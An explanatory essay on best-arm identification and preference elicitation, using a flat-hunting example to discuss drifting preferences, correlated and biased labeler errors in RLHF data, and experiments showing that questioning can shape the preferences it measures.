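(2σ/Δ) · √(K · c · log(K/δ))

rounds and then ask about every product in each round, for 1/(Kc) times as long as it waited. Suppose reviewers are testing five mattresses, with σ = 2, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and that a rating costs as much as one night of waiting. The formula says to wait 38 nights and then collect ratings of all five mattresses on each of the next eight.

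When the gap is unknown, Roychowdhury and colleagues collect ratings at regular intervals and weight each one in proportion to the time since the start. In simulations, both methods used fewer resources than standard algorithms that ask from the beginning. An assistant should therefore let people live with the options before asking about them, if the decision can wait. If a person is getting tired, earlier ratings should get more weight, so the assistant has to know whether the noise is rising or falling.

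### What "best" means when the gaps move

In the last section, a sleepless night between two evenings of questions raised the value of the quiet flat a from 0.9 to 1.3, while the noisy flat c stayed at 1.2. The assistant could aim for any of these:

| Meaning of "best" | Best flat |
| --- | --- |
| Highest average value over the two evenings | c, by 1.2 to 1.1 |
| Highest value on each evening | c on the first, a on the second |
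| Highest value at the end | a, by 1.3 to 1.2 |
| Highest average value in the long run | c, unless more than three nights in four are sleepless |

The assistant could know the person's weights on both evenings exactly and still not know which flat to recommend. Most of the theory avoids this problem by adopting one of these meanings at the start.

### Best on average over the session

*Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in 2018 and now has computer-checked proofs. It defines the best option as the one with the highest total reward over the whole session. The rewards can change in any way, as long as they are fixed in advance and lie between 0 and 1. The learner has a fixed number of queries and sees only the reward of the option it asks about.

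Learners that drop options early are easy to mislead when answers drift. A procedure like RAGE would eliminate an option that did badly in the first few queries, even if it would have done well in the rest. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no procedure does much better than choosing uniformly at random among all the options at every query and importance-weighting the answers.

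When the rewards are stationary, however, querying all options with equal probability wastes queries on options that are clearly bad. With two options, one learner can be nearly optimal under both drifting and stationary rewards without knowing which it faces, because equal probabilities are nearly optimal in both cases. With many options, this is generally impossible. A learner that focuses early on the leading options will learn little about some weaker option, and whether that option is best may depend on its rewards during that early period. How much harder protection against drift makes a stationary problem depends on the gaps between the options' average rewards. In one family of problems with 50 options, it makes the problem about five times as hard.

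Their compromise, P1, asks about each option with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the second-ranked option is half as likely to be chosen as the first, and the third is a third as likely. With ten options, the leader gets 34% of the queries and the last gets 3.4%, compared with 10% each under equal probabilities. P1 never excludes an option, and its guarantee under arbitrary drift is weaker than that of equal probabilities by only a logarithmic factor.

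Xiong and colleagues extend this to options with features. They look for the "counterfactual best treatment", the option that would have given the most total reward if the learner had chosen it every time. In a linear bandit, this is the option with the highest value under the average of all the weight vectors θₜ. Their simplest method draws each question at random from the G-optimal design, which measures every option about equally well. A second method, P1-RAGE, draws from that design with probability one half, and otherwise from the questions that RAGE would select if the current estimates were right.

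The experiments used simulated web pages with several slots and two content options for each slot. Each option's effect on clicks rose and fell in a regular cycle. Two algorithms designed for stationary rewards had error rates from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the size and length of the cycle. Error rates were much more stable for the methods that included the G-optimal design, and P1-RAGE never did worse than the G-optimal design alone.

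### Which comparisons still matter

The G-optimal design can include more comparisons than the decision needs. Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, show which comparisons are necessary. Suppose there are four flats, one for each combination of quiet or noisy and near or far. If the quiet, near flat beats the quiet, far one, nearness has a positive weight. If it also beats the noisy, near one, quietness has a positive weight too. It must then beat the noisy, far flat, so the assistant doesn't need to compare those two.

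In general, we can treat the options as points in a space with one dimension per feature and draw the smallest convex shape that contains them. Only a corner of this shape can be the single best option, and a corner that beats every corner it shares an edge with beats all the other options. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the design that minimises the largest variance among the estimated differences between adjacent corners. They prove this design optimal up to constants in the exponent of the error probability. When many options lie close together around a circle, the design can need far fewer queries than the G-optimal design's guarantee requires.

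Their algorithm chooses all the questions in advance and asks them in random order. It doesn't adapt to the answers, although adapting can reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to d when the person's weights are fixed. The proof of the lower bound shows why the algorithm doesn't adapt. During the first half of the session, two possible people differ slightly in their answers. In the second half, their answers are the same and bring some pair of adjacent options almost level in the total. The learner can't tell during the first half which pair this will be, so it has to measure all of them. If an assistant has to guard against arbitrary changes in someone's values, it may have to give up much of the reduction in questions that made best-arm identification attractive.

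### Moods that come back

A total over the session is a strange target if the person will live with the choice for years. *Almost Minimax Optimal Best Arm Identification in Piecewise Stationary Linear Bandits* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2024) uses a longer-term target. In its model, the weights stay constant for a while and then jump. At each jump, the environment draws a new set of weights, called a context, from a fixed list with fixed probabilities. The learner sees neither the contexts nor the times of the jumps. The best option is the one with the highest average value across contexts, with each context counted in proportion to its probability. This average equals the option's long-run average value if the contexts last equally long on average.

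Hou and colleagues choose this target because an average over the session depends on when the session ends. If the flat-hunter answers questions on one normal evening and one after a sleepless night, the session average weights the two evenings equally, as if half of all nights were sleepless. The real proportion could be one in twenty or nine in ten, and two evenings are too few to estimate it well.

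A simple algorithm averages all the answers and stops only after enough contexts have occurred. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the longest time a context can last, because further questions in the same context don't show how common the others are. The main algorithm, PSεBAI⁺, also detects sudden changes in the answers. After each change, it checks whether the new answers match an earlier context and, if so, combines them with the answers from that context. In simulations it needed far fewer queries than the simple algorithm and was competitive with versions that had access to the contexts. However, it must be given the number of contexts and the shortest and longest times they can last.

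In this model, time passes only when the learner asks a question, but an assistant talking to a person can also wait between questions. If the choice has to last, asking ten questions on each of thirty days is better than asking three hundred in one evening. Both take the same effort, but the single evening measures one mood very precisely, while the thirty days show how often each mood occurs.

### Why following a changing winner is a different problem

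Research on non-stationary dueling bandits also deals with changing preferences, and it uses comparisons, which suit people well. But the goal is to make a good choice in every round. In *ANACONDA*, Kleine Buening and Saha (2023) measure success by dynamic regret, which compares the two options shown in each round with the best option of that round. In their example, the order of two options reverses halfway. A learner that shows only the first option for 1,000 rounds has an average regret of zero relative to either option over the whole session, because each option was best half the time. Its dynamic regret is 250, because it loses ½ in each of the last 500 rounds.

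The ANACONDA algorithm suits a music service that can change the song every few minutes. It keeps retesting options it has stopped showing, in case they have improved. Its dynamic regret after T rounds is at most of order K√(ST), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options and S is the number of times the best option changes. If changes are rare, the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

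Someone signing a lease can't change flats every few minutes, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner's last choice is right. With a million rounds, two options and one change, K√(ST) is 2,000, so the learner could stay within that bound and still be wrong in each of the last thousand rounds. Like ordinary regret, dynamic regret also penalizes the learner for asking about bad options, which best-arm identification does not.

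When people answer by comparing options, "best" can be defined in more than one way, even if their preferences are fixed. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) distinguishes the Condorcet winner, which is more likely than not to beat each other option, from the Borda winner, which has the highest chance of beating an option picked at random. Suppose a person prefers a to b 51% of the time, a to c 51% of the time, and b to c 95% of the time. The Condorcet winner is a, but the Borda winner is b. The two are always the same under the Bradley–Terry model, because it gives each option a single score. If the answers don't fit that model, the two winners can differ and can change at different times.

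### After the last question

Suppose the assistant is trying to identify the option that is best at the end of the session. It can give the latest answers more weight, but this works only if the gaps between options change slowly. If b's lead over a can change by 0.01 per query, an estimate that relies on old answers is out of date, while one that uses only a few recent answers is noisy. With alternating ratings and a standard deviation of 1, a simple average works best when it uses about the last 43 answers. If the lead changes steadily, this estimate lags the true lead by about 0.21 and has a standard error of 0.31, so its typical error is 0.37. A longer session doesn't reduce this error, because the earlier answers are too old to help. A lead of 0.2 may therefore never become clear, whereas in a stationary problem any gap does after enough questions.

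No weighting can protect against a change that comes after the last answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues consider defining the best option as the one with the highest reward in the next round, but reject this because that reward need not depend on anything the learner has seen. Two people might give identical answers to every question, yet the next day one still prefers flat a and the other has come to prefer flat c. As with the garden flat earlier, any procedure has to treat the two alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. To do better, it would need an assumption about how preferences change, such as a limit on how fast they shift or a list of recurring moods.

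Even a perfect forecast of how someone's answers will drift wouldn't settle which answers should decide the choice. Someone booking a hotel for tonight probably wants the option that suits them now, while someone signing a year's lease has more reason to care about the average. After the sleepless night, the flat-hunter might say that they were just tired and that the assistant should ignore that evening's answers. Or they might say that the night taught them how much noise bothers them, and that the first evening's answers no longer count. The ratings could be the same in both cases, so more ratings of quiet and nearness won't settle the question, which is about what the person values.

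## Are the errors in people's answers independent?

Someone whose values never change can still give wrong answers. Best-arm identification allows for this, as long as the errors are independent and average zero. Researchers tend to call all errors noise, but the word covers three separate problems. Errors can be larger for some questions than for others. They can be correlated, so that a person who is wrong once is likely to be wrong again in the same way. They can also be biased, so that even the average of many answers is wrong. An assistant can measure unequal errors and plan its questions around them, but correlated or biased errors break the method's guarantee, and asking more questions doesn't restore it.

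### Errors of unequal size

Suppose the flat-hunter's answers about quiet have a standard deviation of 1, but their answers about nearness, which they have never thought about, have a standard deviation of 3. A procedure given only the range 1 to 3 has to use 3 for every question. The number of queries grows with the variance, so choosing between flats a and b would take 266 questions about quiet instead of 30.

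*Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance* (Weltz, Fiez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this waste by estimating the noise as well as the preferences. The procedure uses half of its first queries to roughly estimate the hidden weights, and the other half to measure how far the answers fall from that estimate's predictions. These gaps show how noisy each kind of question is, and the procedure then favours questions that reveal a lot relative to their noise. Assuming the largest variance for every question multiplies the number of queries by the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, which is 9 in the example. When the noise is estimated, the ratio is added to the number of queries instead of multiplying it. The theory still requires errors that are independent and average zero.

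### What correlated answers are worth

Suppose every answer has an error with variance σ², and the errors in any two answers have correlation ρ. The average of n answers then has variance

(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent answers would have variance σ²/n. The correlated answers are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

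| Correlation | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | No limit on answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the errors in any two people's answers have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred answers give about as much information as nine independent ones, and another nine hundred add less than one more independent answer would. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

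One person's errors are correlated if the person misunderstands the question, repeats a remembered answer or is tired throughout. Errors are also correlated across people if they all follow the same ambiguous instructions. Language models that stand in for human judges show how severe the problem can be. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Errors can be correlated across different models too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families of models were worth about two independent votes, as the title indicates.

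Even a tiny correlation matters when the options are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates that if people prefer one model's replies to another's 55% of the time, detecting the difference nine times in ten takes 1,051 independent judgments. A correlation of 0.0001 raises this to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgments is enough, because they can never provide more information than 1,000 independent ones.

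Lee also looked for correlation in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models, and found almost none between judgments of the same prompt. However, users rarely submit the same prompt twice, so this check was unlikely to find any. Lee also grouped the judgments by prompt rather than by person.

### Stopping too early

After 30 questions about quiet, an assistant that assumes independence calculates a margin of error of 0.45. This is less than flat a's true lead of 0.5, so the assistant will often be ready to stop. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 30 answers carry only as much information as 7.7 independent ones, and the correct margin is 0.88. Even unlimited questions would only reduce it to 0.77, so an assistant that allowed for the correlation would not stop at a lead of 0.5.

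To work out how often the procedure recommends the wrong flat, we can split each error into a part u that stays the same throughout the session and a part that is new in each answer. If the total variance is 1 and the correlation is 0.1, u has variance 0.1. The answers then look exactly like independent answers from someone whose weight for quiet is 0.5 + u. A delta-correct procedure finds the right flat for that imaginary person at least 95% of the time, so when u is below −0.5, it recommends flat b at least 95% of the time.

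If u is normal, it is below −0.5 in 5.7% of sessions, which makes the error rate at least 5.4%, slightly above the promised 5%. The promise is supposed to hold for everyone, including people who care less about quiet, and their error rates are higher. The rate is at least 16% for someone whose weight is 0.3 and at least about 36% for someone whose weight is 0.1. These lower bounds hold for every delta-correct procedure, however many questions it asks.

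An error that raises all ratings equally still cancels, so the danger comes from shared errors that favour one option.

### Errors with a direction

Within a single session, u acts as a constant bias. If each new session, wording or person brings a new u that is as likely to be positive as negative, the errors still cancel when averaged over enough of them. Errors that tend to go in the same direction across sessions, wordings and people don't cancel.

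Suppose flat a is really better than flat b by 0.5, but the assistant shows people photographs of both, and those of flat b were taken on a sunny day. This raises every rating of flat b by 0.7, so b appears better by 0.2. Flat b comes out ahead 76% of the time with 25 ratings of each flat, 92% with 100 and 99.8% with 400. The calculated margin of error also shrinks, so the assistant becomes more confident in the wrong flat. A bias of only 0.3 would leave flat a ahead by 0.2, but it would take about six times as many questions to identify a as the better flat as it would without the bias.

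*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) gives the general condition. If the bias in each option's estimated value can be as large as U in either direction, even infinite data can't show which of two options is better when their true values differ by 2U or less. To be sure about a lead of 0.5, the assistant would have to know that the bias for each flat is below 0.25. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) reach a similar limit in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, where an adversary replaces a fixed share of the answers and the data again determine each option's value only to within a range.

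The answers themselves can't supply the limit on the bias, and collecting some unbiased answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, consider a learner that has old answers that may be biased and can collect new, unbiased ones. Ideally, it would use the old answers to ask fewer questions when they are sound and ignore them when they are misleading. Yang and colleagues prove that no delta-correct procedure can do both without knowing a limit on the bias, even with infinitely many old answers. Their own algorithm takes such a limit as an input.

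### The same question, different answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers developers collect for RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. They looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score replies from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello". Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

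They sorted the 44 cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | What the person was doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | giving a score without having any opinion |
| Constructed preference | 14 | forming a judgment while answering |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | misreading the reply or the task |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | expressing a real view that had not yet settled |

For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

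Forty-four cases are a small sample, and the researchers sorted them by their own judgment. They classed all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. The strong link they report between content and type therefore comes partly from how they sorted the cases. Someone could also give the same greeting different scores because they compare each reply with others they have just seen.

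The sample also leaves out everyone who rated a repeated reply consistently, so it can't show how common contradictions are. Of 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar PRISM prompts, 20% were at least 15 points apart, but fewer than half of these contradictory pairs were about the same reply, so this broader figure doesn't settle the question either.

### The same request in different words

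The PluriHarms analysis includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers consider the same request in different words. In 281 cases, one person rated both prompts in a pair, and in 16.7% of those cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
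| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and reactor prompts produced large differences about equally often. For the app, the differences went in both directions and the averages hardly changed, but for the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, from 80 to 65. Asking more people about that wording would make the estimate of 65 more precise but would not move it closer to 80. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, at least one wording biases many labelers in the same direction. However, a single researcher decided that they are equivalent, and the first prompt, which mentions ignoring alarms, may well strike people as worse.

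In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 7.9% of 392 cases, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower.

### Are inconsistent labelers more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent PluriHarms labelers gave lower harm ratings on average. Larger random errors alone would have left their average ratings about the same as everyone else's. When the researchers split the labelers at the median of an inconsistency score, the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Across all labelers, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers report that filtering out the less consistent labelers flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

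But the inconsistency score compares the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. It doesn't compare repeated answers. Someone who carefully separates trivial from serious privacy prompts therefore gets a higher inconsistency score than someone who rates them all at 90. Those distinctions would also lower the person's average rating.

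The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. It comes from a simulation in which five labelers at a time voted on each prompt. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped verdicts when all five came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If 18.6% combines the two counts, there were about 150 prompts, and using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on about 11% of them.

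These labelers disagree often enough that it matters who is in the pool. Removing the lenient ones helps only if the strict ones are right. If the lenient ratings express real views, removing them introduces a bias toward strictness.

### Inattention and other explanations

People who are bored or careless would also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the type of content. This reply is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for the greetings. Carelessness alone would not lower ratings much more for one wording than for the other, but a person who passes an attention check may still click anywhere on the scale when the item is "Hello".

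Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a noise model can include a separate error rate for every labeler and every item, but argue that the four types of answer need different treatment. For example, they say developers should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but should rewrite a question that people misread. They add that standard noise models are especially bad at handling errors that lean consistently one way.

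Systematic errors don't average out, even in large datasets. But Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how common such errors are and how much they affect trained models, so the errors in people's answers may still largely average out and do little harm to the finished model. They have not shown that filtering or weighting answers by consistency produces a better reward model. They also accept that human preference data may matter less if developers rely more on rewards that a program can check, although people would still decide what counts as safe or acceptable.

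### Could a whole workforce share an error?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way many labelers could make the same error. They hypothesize that people who label under sustained stress, or who see a lot of distressing material, start to prefer replies that comfort and validate over replies that move on to advice.

Suppose a fifth of all judgments come from labelers in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall share of votes for that reply then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, whether there are a hundred labelers or a million. Correlation makes this shift harder to measure. If 1,000 labelers work in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their average vote is only about as precise as that of 48 independent labelers. Hiring more people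 into the same five groups could never raise that number above 50.

Training can enlarge a small shift in people's answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the share of answers favoring the comforting reply rises from 50% to 53%, that reply's lead in reward grows by 0.12. If the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a strength of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

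These values are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that the effect exists. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labelers.

A proposed audit would give language models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly the replies validate the user's feelings. The planned pilot would test only whether these measurements are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompts. Linking any pattern to stress would require data about the labelers or a controlled experiment. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, but those come from the same labelers, so this check would miss the effect if it is real.

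### What repeated questions reveal

The easiest check is to ask some questions twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Where the first preference had been slight, they chose the same one again in only 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance.

People can be much more stable on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people who rated the similarity of two texts gave stable ratings when they saw the same pair again later in reverse order. But agreement between different people about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each person may have had a settled idea of what "similar" means that differed from other people's.

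Asking someone the same question repeatedly measures only the part of their error that changes from one occasion to the next. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will give the same answers every time. If the developers meant something else, all of those answers contain the same error, but the person's consistency makes them look like an ideal labeler.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With 18 repeats, a person's true rate of agreement could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower than the observed one, so the check can identify only very erratic labelers. They also suggest asking some questions in two versions to detect the effects of wording. For labelers who understand the criteria differently, they recommend interviews and statistical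 comparisons between groups.

Varying the wording can also reduce the effect of correlated errors. If all hundred answers are to one wording and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they give as much information as about nine independent answers. If the assistant divides the questions evenly among five wordings, and the errors from different wordings are independent, the hundred answers give as much information as about 34 independent ones. This assumes that the five wordings mean the same thing and don't all mislead in the same direction.

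### A separate term for each labeler

When several people answer the same questions, a statistical model can estimate how each of them departs from the average. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), accounting for these departures changed the conclusion. Three people rated the output of eight AI systems on 290 items. The differences between the systems looked decisive when compared with the leftover noise in single ratings, with an F-ratio of 18.62, where chance would produce about 1. But the three people favoured different systems, and when compared with that variation, the ratio was 0.59, so the ratings gave no reason to think that any system was better in general. Even hundreds of ratings from one person mostly measure that person's taste, so they provide very little information about what someone else would like.

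A term for each labeler can represent generosity, carelessness or a personal liking for one system, but it can't reveal an error that everyone makes. If the sunny photographs raise every labeler's rating of flat b by 0.7, the ratings are equally consistent with flat b really being 0.7 better. If only one person answers, the model can't even separate that person's errors from their tastes.

### A new labeler for every judgment

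If each answer comes from a different person, one person's misunderstanding or remembered answer can affect only one of them. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) had people compare pairs of text passages to find the best replies to search queries, and required a different person for each judgment of the same pair.

This rule makes some algorithms impractical. In simulations with 100 passages and 1,000 comparisons, one standard dueling-bandit algorithm needed between 31 and 93 different people to judge the pair it compared most often. Yan and colleagues chose a simpler method that needed two to five. This method has no theoretical guarantee, but it found the single best passage in about half of the simulations, while none of the standard algorithms did so in more than 14%. Crowd workers then provided 10,697 usable judgments at just under 36 cents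 each. A second round of judgments for the last stage shared a best passage with the first round for only 22 of 50 queries. Small numbers of judgments and passages of similar quality could explain much of this, even if all the errors were independent.

The rule also applies only within a pair. Each worker judged ten different pairs in one task, so a careless or confused worker could still affect several comparisons. And since all the workers saw the same instructions, an error caused by them would affect every judgment.

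Using new labelers also changes whose preferences the answers describe. New labelers can help find the passage most people prefer, but thirty strangers can't tell an assistant how much the flat-hunter values quiet. With a single person, the assistant can only try to make the errors less alike by asking on different days and in different ways. If an error persists through all of this, the assistant can detect it only with another kind of evidence, such as how well the person sleeps during a trial night in each flat.

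## What if the question changes the preference it is meant to measure?

After a trial night in a flat, a person knows how well they slept there, but they may also have learned that noise bothers them more than they thought, or started listening for it. Ordinary questions can have similar effects. Bandit theory doesn't account for this. In the equation rₜ = xₜᵀθ + ηₜ, the question xₜ determines which part of θ the answer reveals and how precisely, but doesn't change θ. Even the mood shifts modelled by Zierahn and colleagues, which may depend on earlier questions, leave the gaps between options unchanged.

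Suppose instead that every question about quiet raises the weight of quiet in the flat-hunter's answers by 0.02. After 20 questions the weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, the same increase as after the sleepless night, and the quiet flat a has again overtaken flat c, which is noisy but very near work.

This change comes from the asking itself, so every extra question adds to it, whereas drift that comes with time affects long sessions most. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of the answers estimates the original weight most accurately after about 17 questions, with a typical error of 0.29. After 30 questions, the number that seemed enough to choose between flats a and b, the typical error is 0.34. An assistant that knew the weight was rising steadily could fit a line through the answers and extrapolate back to the weight before the first question or forward to the weight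 after the last, but the answers don't determine which of the two it should use.

### Three explanations for the same answers

The questions may have changed only the person's answers. If barking dogs kept coming up, the person may have overstated how much noise would bother them. In that case they would be as content in a noisy flat as before, so the right weight is still 0.5 and the assistant should recommend flat c.

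Or the questions may have informed the person, perhaps by reminding them of a year when they lived above a bar and slept badly. In that case 0.9 was the better figure all along, and the assistant should recommend flat a.

It's also possible that the questions changed what the person wants. Someone who would have slept through the traffic outside flat c might lie awake listening to it after twenty questions about noise. The weights they gave to noise early and late in the questioning were both right at the time, and the recommendation depends on which one should count.

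No bandit algorithm can tell these cases apart, because they produce identical answers, but other evidence can help. If the wording caused the effect, it should mostly disappear when the assistant asks again a week later in neutral words. If the person learned something about themselves, other ways of learning it, such as a trial night, should lead to about the same weight. If the questions created the preference, someone who had answered twenty questions about commuting instead would have ended up with different weights and kept them.

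### Bets that people choose but price lower

How often each of these happens depends partly on what a preference is before anyone asks about it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes three views, which Tversky and Thaler had illustrated with a joke about baseball umpires. In the first, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some error. In the second, people know their values directly, like the multiplication table. In the third, people construct their values while answering. Best-arm identification assumes the first view, with errors that average to zero. Slovic argues that the evidence fits the third view better.

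Much of that evidence concerns preference reversals. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

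So for most people who chose the safer bet, an assistant that asks for comparisons would identify that bet as the better one, while an assistant that asks for prices would identify the long shot. Each assistant would draw the right conclusion from the answers it collected. The form of the question therefore affects which option the assistant picks, as well as how much it learns from each answer.

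Slovic attributes the reversals mainly to people putting too high a price on the long shot, because a question about money draws their attention to the amounts they could win. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occurred in an experiment without gambles, where 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

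Someone who believes in stable preferences can accept all this and say that the pricing question distorts the report, but it is hard to find an undistorted question to compare it with. Choosing is also a response to a question, and Slovic points out that even if a price is too high relative to a choice, the choice isn't necessarily the true preference. The experiments show that at least one of the two formats fails to measure a stable preference, but they don't rule out that one exists.

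### Preferences that people discover

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They paid participants real money, controlled for the order of the questions and tested for bargaining tactics, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and were heavily penalized for being inconsistent.

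Plott's (1996) discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. If this is right, an assistant should treat people's early answers as practice and rely on those they give after living with some consequences, much as the mattress reviewers gave more reliable ratings after several weeks.

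However, the market experiments support this view less than they seem to. Someone who loses money whenever their prices and choices disagree will learn to make them agree, but they can do that by changing either one. If practice helps people discover a preference they already have, those who start with different question formats should end up with the same ranking. If it only makes each person stick to the ranking they formed first, they have constructed a preference and then become consistent about it. The distinction matters less for everyday choices, where feedback will correct many mistakes, than for choices people rarely make, such as renting a flat.

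### Swapped choices that labelers didn't report

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that labelers' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. Developers can give each labeler a different random order so that no single order biases the whole dataset. This doesn't help an assistant questioning one person, because that person sees the questions in only one order.

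Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labelers notice when someone replaces the preference they have just expressed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For ten of the pairs, they then explained their choice with only one reply on the screen. In four of those ten, the page secretly showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In 91% of the 200 swaps, the explanation didn't mention anything wrong. Thirty-nine of the 50 people reported none of their four swaps.

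One participant had chosen a reply about how people came to associate Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But such cases were a minority:

| Content of the explanation | Swaps |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the swap | 18 |
| Matched the reply on the page | 42 |
| Matched the reply the person had really chosen | 69 |
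| Too vague to match to either | 71 |

So in about one explanation in five, people defended the reply they had rejected, while a third of the explanations still fit the original choice. Some people may have noticed the swap without saying so. Nine participants who never mentioned a swap in their explanations described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the preference changed. Wu would have had to ask people to choose between the same two replies again to find that out. The 91% is also not an error rate for ordinary labels, because participants had recorded their real choice before the swap. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been close, and it's easy to find something good to say about either of two similar replies. Stronger evidence of change comes from earlier experiments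 that Wu cites, in which people's later choices between faces, and their voting intentions, moved towards answers they had never given.

Reading an answer back for confirmation ("so you preferred flat B?") is therefore only a weak check against an assistant's own recording errors. It may even make things worse if the person accepts the mistake and starts to think of reasons for it.

People are probably easiest to sway when they like two options about equally, and best-arm identification concentrates its questions on those pairs. Wu has some evidence of how errors on such pairs can affect a reward model. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of training pairs changed the preferences of the smaller of two reward models on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the same number of labels on the clearest pairs changed them on 23%.

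### Training people to fit the model

Influence can also be deliberate and well meant. If a learning algorithm assumes that people judge in a certain way, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach. They used a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

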